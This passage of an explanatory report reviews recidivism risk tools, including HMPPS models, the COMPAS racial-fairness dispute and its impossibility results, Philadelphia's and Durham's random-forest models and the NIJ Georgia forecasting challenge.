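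This model was only research, but Setchi and colleagues recommend using prison incidents and EBMs in future HMPPS scores, so the work could affect how officers assess people even if nobody ever uses the model itself. The health data were less useful than the ministry had expected. Among men, no health variable was among the 100 most useful. Among women, psychological problems such as depression ranked eighth, but none of the four variables on psychiatric problems reached the top 40. These variables relied mostly on what people told their officers, so better medical records might predict more, though using them would intrude further on privacy.

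### What happened next

Three months after the study appeared, HMPPS's guidance listed the Serious Violent Reoffending Predictor (SVRP) in place of SNSV. The study's recommendations probably had little influence on this change, because it came so soon afterwards. The guidance describes actuarial instruments in general as using "statistical or machine learning algorithms" that add up weighted risk factors, which could mean either a logistic regression or an EBM.

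The examples of static and dynamic factors in HMPPS's guidance do not include violence in prison, the study's best new predictor for men. HMPPS tells officers to consider behaviour in custody when they make their own judgement of the risk.

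## COMPAS in Florida: the disputes over fairness and over simple rules

Setchi and colleagues checked their models for fairness by comparing false positive rates between ethnic groups. Craik and colleagues instead compared predicted and actual reoffending within each group. A dispute over COMPAS, an American risk score, showed that the same tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### The instrument and the people in the data

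COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. Northpointe developed it in 1998, and by 2018 officials had used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that COMPAS was originally meant to help staff plan and manage the cases of people already in the correctional system, not to guide sentencing. Its users have included New York's parole board and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections.

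The main version has 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. A secret formula produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores rank people against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

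Almost all the public evidence on COMPAS comes from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. It dropped those scored on probation, on parole or at other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. The data therefore provide little direct evidence of how well COMPAS works for people on probation.

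### What ProPublica found

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The method is set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists matched the scores to court and jail records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, even if it did not lead to a conviction. They treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Their error rates cover 7,214 people, including these two groups:

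| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have the higher-risk label. White defendants had a much higher false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had labelled low risk.

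ProPublica also ran a regression, which found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for age, sex, previous offences, the current charge and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error rates, because the regression left out most of the questionnaire. It also put everyone under 25 in one age group, so if the Black defendants in that group were younger, part of the effect of age would appear as an effect of race.

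### The replies

Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended. Three criminologists reached a similar conclusion from ProPublica's own data. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, examined 5,278 Black and White defendants over the same two years:

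| COMPAS band | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for White defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Once a regression included the COMPAS score, race no longer had a statistically significant association with reoffending. A given score therefore meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both races, which is what researchers in this dispute mean by calibration. The low band is a partial exception, because Black defendants in it reoffended more often than White defendants, by six percentage points, which is too large a gap to put down to chance. That gap counts against the claim that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

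Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. But when they counted only the high band as high risk, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. Both rates fell, but the ratio between them rose from about two to almost three.

Their objection to ProPublica's choice of people is stronger. Northpointe had developed the reoffending scales for people under supervision after a conviction, and ProPublica had removed those people from its analysis. This limits what the results can show about probation, though it does not excuse Broward County for using the scales on defendants awaiting trial.

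COMPAS was much less well calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend. The tool correctly labels a share of them, (1 − false negative rate), as high risk. For each correct label there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying these together gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

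false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate in two groups with different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 400 |
| High risk and reoffended | 350 | 280 |
| High risk and did not reoffend | 210 | 168 |
| Precision | 62.5% | 62.5% |
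| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 210/500 = 42% | 168/600 = 28% |

Group A's false positive rate is higher in this example even though nobody has treated the group more harshly. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in it, and the number flagged by mistake is divided by a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

Equalising the false positive rates would create a different inequality. To bring Group A's rate down to 28% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 53% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. Raising Group B's rate to 42% at the same precision is impossible, because even if the tool caught all 400 of that group's reoffenders, the false positive rate would be only 40%.

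In Broward County, p / (1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the Black false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times the White rate. The actual ratio was 1.91, so the difference in base rates can account for most of the gap. The rest arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, though its slightly higher precision for Black defendants narrowed the gap a little.

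### An impossibility theorem

Someone might hope to avoid the conflict by using probabilities instead of a high-risk label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% reoffend.
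- **Balance among reoffenders:** their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance among non-reoffenders:** their average score is also the same in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason is short. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

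p = px + (1 − p)y, which gives p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case x is 1 and y is 0, so the fraction on the right is undefined and places no limit on p.

When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions but does not necessarily do so. Giving everybody the base rate as their score would meet them, but that score would be useless for deciding whom to supervise. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

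The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including an officer's judgement, so replacing COMPAS with human estimates would not remove the conflict. It would also make the errors harder to see if nobody recorded the estimates.

### Which kind of fairness matters?

The mathematics does not determine which condition to give up. Chouldechova argues that unequal error rates are most harmful when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. If everyone labelled higher-risk in Broward County had been given six extra months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would have served an average of 1.3 months more than White defendants who did not reoffend (6 × the 21-point gap in false positive rates). If the label led only to a place on a useful course, the same gap would favour Black defendants. Probation supervision can both help and burden people, so the right test depends on how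 officers use the score.

Choosing the cut-off also involves a value judgement. If missing a reoffender is r times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the least harmful policy is to flag everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1 / (1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cut-off between 28% and 6%. At those cut-offs, even the average defendant in COMPAS's low band would count as high risk. In one of the cases that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) worked through with the Broward data, the chosen weights put the cut-off at 15%, which meant detaining more people.

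### Faults in the Broward data

ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend. For example, if two people were scored in December 2014 and only one had a new arrest three months later, ProPublica kept that person but dropped the other because the records ended before the two years were up.

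Because of the mistake, the data included over 40% too many reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the two-year base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the second only from people who did. Precision depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the data, so it would fall from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but its data make a COMPAS label look more reliable than it was.

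ProPublica also made smaller errors when it matched records by name and date of birth. It found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. The base rate for violence is 11% in ProPublica's error tables but 17% in the data that Flores and colleagues used, because the two samples include different people.

Uneven policing is a more fundamental problem, and probably a larger one here than in the OASys tests, because ProPublica counted arrests instead of convictions and cautions. Researchers who develop fairness methods still use the Broward data as a standard test. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) uses the data but acknowledges that it has been heavily criticized for measurement errors and for being far removed from real decisions.

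### What the reanalyses of 2025 and 2026 add

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examines how long people went without a new arrest and whether anything beyond the risk score contributes to racial differences. Of its 8,690 defendants, 2,410 had a new arrest. The others are treated as censored on the day the records end, which avoids the mistake that Barenstein found. Follow-up began at release and could last up to 39 months, with a median of 27, so the 28% rearrest rate is not comparable with the two-year rates.

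*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (August 2026) argues that the racial bias is real and estimates it at 12% to 19%, using three methods designed to isolate the effect of race on the score. These methods can adjust only for facts in the data, which do not include most of the COMPAS answers. If Black and White defendants answered the questions on work or drug use differently, the methods would count the effect of those differences as bias. The paper also estimates a bias against Hispanic people, whereas ProPublica's regression found that they had lower scores than comparable White defendants. These estimates seem to depend heavily on the method.

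The same paper concludes that the data are less informative about Black and Hispanic people because predictions for them are less often correct. In ProPublica's tables, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of White defendants. But COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each group, since the AUCs were almost identical. A group with a reoffending rate near 50% is harder to label correctly, because a guess that nobody will reoffend is wrong about half the time.

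*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) analyses the low precision of labels for rare violence using the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. ProPublica's figures for the violence score give a ratio of 53% / 28%, or 1.9, and a precision of 20%. The ratio would have to be above 7.8 for the label to be right more than half the time, because about 7.8 people had no new violent arrest for each person who had one.

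The paper then adds uneven policing, using an invented example in which two groups have the same 3% base rate, but heavier policing has given more of one group's non-reoffenders a criminal record. Precision is above 50% in the less-policed group and 11% in the more heavily policed group. The Broward County data don't show this pattern, since precision was slightly higher for Black defendants. But heavier policing could hide the pattern by also leading to more new arrests among the people the tool had flagged.

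### Two facts against 137 questions

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending more accurately than ordinary people. Their 2018 study, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used 1,000 defendants chosen at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's data. Online participants were paid a small fee to read 50 short descriptions each, giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and previous record. They predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's answer counted as the group's prediction.

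| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| One lay person, on average | 62% |
| Majority of 20 lay people | 67.0% |
| Logistic regression with seven facts | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression with age and previous convictions only | 67% |

Another 20 people per defendant were also told the defendant's race, and their majority was right 66.5% of the time. Predicting that none of the 7,214 defendants would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. Farid told GCN (2018) that the problem was a limit on how accurately reoffending can be predicted, not a lack of sophistication in COMPAS.

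The contrast between two facts and 137 questions is misleading. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questions identify a person's needs and do not count towards the risk score. Like many OASys questions, they are mainly useful for planning. The company also objected that Dressel and Farid had not tested their models on data from elsewhere. This is fair, because a formula fitted in Broward County has an advantage there over one built for national sale. Even so, the study is good evidence that the county could have replaced the secret score with a two-line formula without losing accuracy.

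The comparison with people is less convincing. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, points out that the descriptions contained almost nothing except good predictors. A real case file is full of irrelevant and misleading detail. The volunteers were also offered a $5 bonus for being right more than 65% of the time, and constant feedback taught them what to look for. COMPAS still did significantly better than the average individual, which is the more relevant comparison because probation services do not pool the judgments of 20 officers on each case.

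Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found that individual volunteers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Bansak also treated the share of each defendant's 20 volunteers who predicted reoffending as a probability. These probabilities were badly calibrated, with too many near 0% and 100%, while those from logistic regression and boosted trees were much better calibrated. The test is somewhat unfair to the volunteers because they had given only yes-or-no answers. If all 20 believed a man had a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 would say yes and the share would be 100%.

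### When people do worse

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, removed that problem by asking for probabilities. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people and varied the feedback, the base rate and the amount of information. These are the shares of correct predictions for Broward defendants, counting any probability above 50% as a yes:

| | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | New arrest for violence (base rate 11%) |
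|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

The first column repeats Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Probation officers rarely find out quickly whether a prediction was right, so they are closer to the people without feedback. But the formulas' 89% accuracy is the same as they would get by predicting no violence for anyone.

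A test of ranking gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues used records from a south-western state where 9% of people returned to prison, and added ten facts about things like work, education and drug use. The half of the group that lay people ranked riskiest included 58% of those who returned, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The half ranked riskiest by the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, an established points-based tool, included 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by a logistic regression included 80%.

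The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but gave people little or no help. Farid's ceiling may therefore apply more to predictions from the few facts in the Broward data than to prediction in general. Lin and colleagues tested lay people, not probation officers, but their results fit the older evidence that fixed rules usually predict better than unaided judgement.

### Rules short enough to print on a card

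If a formula is better than a person but need not be complicated, it can be open to inspection. In 2017 a team led by Cynthia Rudin of Duke University published a list of rules that predicted reoffending in Broward County as well as COMPAS did, as GCN reported. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

1. men aged 18 to 20
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
3. anyone with more than three previous offences.

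For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A computer program chose the rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is one percentage point, an extra rule is added only if it corrects more than one prediction in 100. The program discards whole families of lists that cannot score better than the best one so far, until it has proved that no better list exists.

A defendant can check such a list in seconds and point out a mistake in the record, which is much harder with COMPAS. Rudin's group found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and surprisingly low scores, but could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a miscalculation or a legitimate part of the secret formula.

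The list gives only a yes or no prediction. A man of 19 with no record gets the same prediction as a man of 40 with 20 previous offences, so an officer cannot use it to decide whom to see first. A short points table solves this by adding a few whole numbers into a score, much as Burgess did, except that a computer chooses the points. The list is easy to read, but that does not make it fair, since it treats young men as high risk because of their age and sex alone.

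Rudin's group later compared simple and complex models on data from Florida and Kentucky, for six types of crime and two follow-up periods. Several of the simple models, including some that fit in a small table, predicted as well as the complex ones. These simple models also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a points scale that American courts use before trial. The new models had the advantage of being trained on local data, and the group found that each area needs a model trained on its own records.

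## Random forests and a forecasting contest: Philadelphia, Durham and Georgia

In November 2011, Philadelphia's probation department began using a model made up of 500 decision trees, with 8.74 million branching and end points in total. Its developers hoped that such a flexible method, applied to almost 120,000 past cases, would find patterns that simpler scales miss.

### How a random forest votes

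Boosting, the method behind XGBoost, grows small trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before. A random forest grows large trees separately and lets them vote. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, set out the steps for Philadelphia:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases for each tree.
2. At each branching point, pick three of the 12 available facts at random and split the cases on whichever of the three best separates the outcomes.
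3. Keep splitting until everyone in a group had the same outcome or no further split helps.
4. Run each new case through all 500 trees. The outcome with the most votes is the forecast, and a tie goes to the higher risk.

One tree in the Philadelphia forest first divided people by whether their first adult charge for violence came before the age of 26. One path through the tree had 12 splits and ended in two groups of three cases each. A forecast based on three cases is almost worthless, but different trees make different mistakes, and voting cancels many of them out. If 500 trees each had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would almost always be right. Real trees share many mistakes because they learn from the same records, but choosing cases and facts at random makes the trees less alike.

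Each tree leaves out some cases, known as "out-of-bag" cases, so analysts can test the forest on each case using only the trees that did not learn from it.

### Making one error count for more than another

A forest that weights all errors equally will seldom forecast a rare offence. If two people in a group at the end of a branch committed a serious offence and eight did not, the tree votes for "no serious offence", as it does in every group where serious offenders are a minority.

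Analysts can change this by oversampling the rare outcome. If each serious offender is five times as likely as anyone else to enter a tree's sample, the two serious offenders count as ten, which reverses the vote. The tree now votes "serious" for any group in which more than one person in six commits a serious offence. The forest misses fewer serious offenders but produces more false positives.

Philadelphia's managers first said that missing one serious offender was as bad as wrongly flagging ten other people. The resulting model labelled far more people high risk than officers could supervise, so the developers built another. In the out-of-bag test, the 2011 model made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives, or about 2.6 false positives for every false negative.

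The figure of 2.6, which Barnes and Hyatt call the "cost ratio", mainly reflects how many people the department had the capacity to watch closely, rather than a judgement by managers that a missed offender was 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Because it is a ratio of error counts, it also depends on the people tested and the model's accuracy. When the researchers ran the same model on older cases, the ratio was 2.0, though nobody's view of the harm had changed.

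### Philadelphia's three risk classes

In 2005 the department supervised most people in the same way, with a monthly office visit of 10 to 15 minutes. Its managers asked criminologists at the University of Pennsylvania to help them concentrate on the most dangerous people. The statistician Richard Berk supplied the method, and the department began using the first model in March 2009.

The model sorted each new case by the charges it predicted within two years. High risk meant a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. Moderate risk meant a charge for any other crime, and low risk meant no new charge. Managers decided they could handle about 15% of cases as high risk, and adding burglary and simple assault to the definition would have made that group too large.

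Barnes and Hyatt tested the 2011 model on out-of-bag cases from 2002 to 2007 and on cases from 2001, which were not used to build it.

| | Out-of-bag test, 2002–2007 | Separate test, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 119,935 | 15,088 |
| Correct forecasts | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Correct if every case is called low risk | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| Base rate of serious charges | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Precision of the high-risk label | 37.8% | 20.9% |
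| Share of serious offenders labelled high risk | 61.4% | 35.0% |

Barnes and Hyatt call the fall in overall accuracy slight and suggest that the 2001 group was somewhat different. But precision for serious offending and the share of serious offenders the model identified both fell by more than two-fifths.

A likelier explanation is that the first test was too easy. Each forecast was for a case, and the 119,988 cases in the building data belonged to 71,976 people. A man with two cases that began a month apart would have almost the same facts and usually the same outcome in both. A tree could learn from one case and then be tested on the other. Large trees are especially likely to memorise individuals in this way. The department's 2010 model, which had about a seventh as many branching points, showed no drop (59.7% in the first test and 60.0% in the second).

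The model separated the 2001 cases by risk, although calling them all low risk would have been right more often. Within two years, 21% of high-risk cases led to a serious charge, compared with 11% of moderate-risk and 5% of low-risk cases. After eight years the figures were 45%, 27% and 14%.

Barnes and Hyatt also state that people labelled high risk in the first test were "more than 13 times more likely" than others to commit a serious offence. That figure is the ratio of the odds. The rates in their table, 37.8% and 4.4%, differ by a factor of 8.6. In the 2001 test, the rates differ by a factor of three.

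The researchers compared their three live models with each other, but not with a logistic regression on the same 12 facts, so none of this shows that a random forest was needed.

### Postcodes and secrecy

The number of previous stays in the city's jails was the most useful predictor, followed by the person's zip code (postcode). The model rated more than a quarter of cases from one part of West Philadelphia as high risk. Three other predictors, including past charges for sexual offences, added almost nothing to accuracy. Managers had them included because they thought the model could not be defended politically without them.

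*How computers are predicting crime* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2017) reported that the department had dropped zip codes. The department would not list the remaining factors or release its annual checks of the model, although its head said the model was performing as expected. Berk thought the secrecy was a mistake and told the newspaper that there was nothing to hide.

The people the model rated often knew nothing about it. Darnell Gates left jail in 2018 and had to report every week because the model had labelled him high risk, a reason he learned from a reporter (The New York Times, *An Algorithm That Grants Freedom, or Takes It Away*, 2020). A former probation officer said in an affidavit that when someone labelled high risk was arrested again, the department automatically told the jail not to release them. A spokesman denied this and said supervisors reviewed every such order. Berk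 said the model was not designed for that decision.

### A trial of lighter supervision

A low score may partly reflect supervision that worked. Philadelphia is unusual because researchers tested this possibility by experiment.

Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, used an earlier random forest to predict which people would not face a serious charge within two years. In September 2007 they randomly assigned 800 of these people to two officers with about 400 cases each, and left 759 under ordinary supervision. These offenders had an average of 21 previous charges, and nearly two-thirds had been in jail, but their average age was 41.

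| Within one year | Lighter supervision | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Office visits (annual rate) | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Any new charge | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| New serious charge | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Time in the local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of the differences in charges or jail was statistically significant, and a follow-up at 18 months also found no significant differences. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluations, rates the scheme "promising" (*Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*).

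The trial gives more reassurance about serious crime than about crime in general. For any new charge, the standard margin of error runs from 2.6 percentage points fewer under lighter supervision to 4.6 points more, so the rate could have risen from 15% to almost 20%. For serious charges, it runs from 2.9 points fewer to 0.1 points more, so any increase was probably very small. Ordinary supervision was also light in practice. Policy called for monthly visits, but people attended fewer than half that many.

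The result supports supervising these people less, however they are identified. The trial did not test whether a random forest identifies them better than a short points scale would, because no group was chosen using a points scale.

The time saved is useful only if officers can put it to good use elsewhere. In a second trial, in 2010 and 2011, the department randomly assigned 832 men newly forecast as high risk to intensive or regular supervision, according to CrimeSolutions. Hyatt and Barnes, who ran the trial, found no significant difference in new charges after a year. The men under intensive supervision were more likely to abscond, break the conditions of their probation and be locked up.

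### Durham: a forecast in the custody suite

Geoffrey Barnes later helped Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, build a similar model. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was trained on 104,000 custody records from a five-year period, each with a two-year follow-up, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. It used the same three classes as the Philadelphia model. Most of its inputs concerned past offending, and the rest included age, sex and where the person lived.

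Durham's police force wanted the forecasts for a decision that custody officers make soon after an arrest. The force ran a programme called Checkpoint, which let some people avoid prosecution if they kept to a four-month contract and dealt with the causes of their offending. It was meant for people at moderate risk.

Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that HART's developers deliberately made it overestimate risk more often than it underestimated it. The developers called overestimates "cautious" errors and underestimates "dangerous" ones. The campaign group Fair Trials lists this "deliberate over-estimation" among the tool's flaws. Philadelphia had made the same choice, but a cautious error there meant more visits to an office, while in Durham it could deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal conviction. The case for tolerating many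 such errors was therefore weaker in Durham.

In Durham's tests, accuracy again fell on new cases. The forecast class was right about 69% of the time in the data used to build the model and about 63% of the time for people arrested in 2013. Press reports gave much higher figures, such as 98% for low-risk forecasts and 88% for high-risk ones in ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. Those figures probably count a low-risk forecast as wrong only if the person commits a serious offence, and a high-risk forecast as wrong only if the person commits no offence.

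During a two-year pilot, custody officers made their own forecasts alongside HART's. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that the tool was slightly better overall. The pilot was a fairer test than Dressel and Farid's contest between COMPAS and online volunteers, because the officers were experienced and had the person in front of them. Still, the advantage is small for such a complex model, especially as a simple scale may also have beaten the officers.

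The model's use of postcodes caused the most argument. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Barnes and Durham's head of criminal justice, acknowledges that it could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on the postcodes rated riskiest, they will arrest more people there, and the next version of the model will rate those postcodes as riskier still. The force planned to remove one of the model's two postcode variables.

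This kind of loop can occur only if the police use the forecasts, or the beliefs behind them, to decide where to patrol, but HART assessed people only after arrest. A more direct objection is that two people with identical records could fall into different classes because of what their neighbours had done, and one might face prosecution while the other did not.

Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* dates HART's use from 2016 to 2021, while Kent and colleagues give 2018 to 2021. The earlier date probably includes the pilot. Durham stopped using HART because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing it to meet ethical and legal standards. Any comparison of methods should include this upkeep. Simple scales also go out of date, as the sexual reoffending scores did, but analysts can find the fault and re-estimate a few weights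 much more easily than they can rebuild and re-examine a random forest.

### Georgia: a contest with a common yardstick

Philadelphia and Durham each tested one method on their own data. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, invited anyone to forecast the same outcomes for the same people. Contestants received the records of about 18,000 people released from prison to parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, which showed whether police had arrested them for a new offence. They then forecast the chance of an arrest in the first, second and third year for another 7,807 people, as the institute explains in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*. The three rounds drew 57, 55 and 60 entries.

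The judges used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y (1 for an arrest, 0 for none):

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is zero, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the person is arrested and 0.09 if not. If 30% of a group are arrested and everyone gets a forecast of 30%, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Forecasting 50% for everyone always gives 0.25.

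Unlike the AUC, the Brier score penalises bad calibration as well as bad ranking, and lower scores are better. The only student entry in the first year scored 0.389 for men, according to the institute's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results*. Giving everyone a 50% chance of reoffending would have scored 0.25.

About 30% of the Georgia parolees were arrested in the first year, so a forecaster who assigned everyone that probability would get a Brier score of about 0.209. In *Multi-Horizon Rearrest Prediction*, a later unsigned project on the contest data, a recalibrated XGBoost model scored 0.188, about a tenth lower, with an AUC of 0.70. The contest winners used the same data, so their improvement over the base rate is unlikely to have been very different.

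The leading teams mostly relied on boosting and ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models. One first-year winner used the forecasts of many models, including forecasts for other years, as inputs to further models. Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler, whose small team won several prizes, used XGBoost. In *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), they report that many of the methods they tried performed almost equally well. The prizes therefore depended on differences that would hardly matter to a parole officer.

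### A fairness prize for forecasting nobody

The institute also gave prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair to Black and White parolees:

fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap between the Black and White false positive rates)

Here a higher score is better. A forecast of at least 50% counted as a prediction of arrest.

Critics pointed out that a contestant could remove the gap in false positive rates by predicting no arrests. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.190 and a gap of three percentage points. Its fairness score is 0.81 × 0.97, or 0.786. Now suppose a tenth of the people have a true risk of 60%, and the contestant lowers their forecasts to just under 50%. This adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score. With every forecast below 50%, nobody counts as a predicted arrest, so both false positive rates are zero and the fairness score rises to 0.809.

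Circo and Wheeler did this. Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, wrote that the team had "biased our predictions to meet the racial fairness constraint". The team still won an overall accuracy prize in the second round, which confirms that the trick barely reduced accuracy. In their later paper, they call their solution trivial and discuss better rules.

A parole service could not use such a model to treat people more fairly. It would have to lower the cut-off to identify anyone for extra supervision, and the gap between Black and White false positive rates could then return. In the unsigned project, that gap was 0.2 percentage points at a cut-off of 50% and 11.6 points at a cut-off near 25%. A better rule would require the gap to be measured at the cut-off the service intends to use, or require every contestant to flag the same share of people.

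### Comparing many methods on the same records

The Dutch researchers Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden compared methods more systematically in *Which method predicts recidivism best?* (2013). They used national conviction records to test how well logistic regression, another classical method and a range of machine-learning methods predicted general, violent and sexual reoffending. The classical methods did as well as the newer ones or better. Performance differed only slightly between methods for general and violent reoffending, and by more for sexual reoffending, which is much rarer.

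That study did not fully test random forests and boosting, so Tollenaar and van der Heijden returned to the question in 2019 with Dutch data and older records from North Carolina prisons. The automatic methods were no better than a carefully specified regression at predicting whether a person would reoffend, though boosting was slightly better at predicting how soon. The researchers still recommended trying flexible methods, because if one clearly outperformed the regression, analysts would know that the regression had missed something.

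The Ministry of Justice's later comparison for serious violence, where boosting beat logistic regression slightly, fits the same pattern. The result depends on the regression being carefully specified, though, because one that treats the effect of age as linear is easy to beat.

### Why the gain is usually small

Flexible methods have an advantage when risk follows a pattern that the regression formula can't represent. In Philadelphia, the chance of a high-risk forecast fell steeply from the youngest ages to about 27, stayed level until 40 and then dropped to almost nothing by 50. The random forest found this curve without analysts having to specify it. But once analysts have seen the curve, they can put it into a regression, as the developers of OGP2 did with four age terms. The Copas rate similarly lets a regression use an insight about the speed of offending, by expressing it as a single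 number.

Flexible methods can also find interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another, but these often matter less than one might expect. Suppose 22% of older men with short records reoffend, 50% of older men with long records and 45% of young men with short records. A logistic regression that fits these three groups and adds the effects of youth and a long record would predict 74% for young men with long records. If the true figure is 85%, the prediction is 11 points too low. Correcting it would not change the AUC, because this group already ranks highest. An interaction improves the ranking only if it changes the order in which people are ranked, for example when a fact raises the risk of young men but lowers that of older ones.

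Finding such reversals requires data on many people. An analyst needs about 1,100 people in each group to tell a 25% reoffending rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence. If three traits are unrelated and each applies to a fifth of the population, only 80 people in 10,000 have all three. A flexible model trained on a few thousand cases will find plenty of combinations, but many of them will be due to chance. A simple formula cannot fit these chance combinations, which is one reason its accuracy falls less on new people.

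Beyond a few strong factors, there is also little left to find in the data. Age and previous convictions provide most of the information in a typical criminal record, and even models with only two factors do well in Broward County. Two men of the same age with the same record differ mostly in things that are missing from the data or haven't happened yet, such as a new job, a relapse or a chance meeting with an old friend. Luck also affects whether the police catch them. If everyone in a group really has a 30% chance of arrest, no algorithm can get a Brier score below 0.21 for that group, except by luck.

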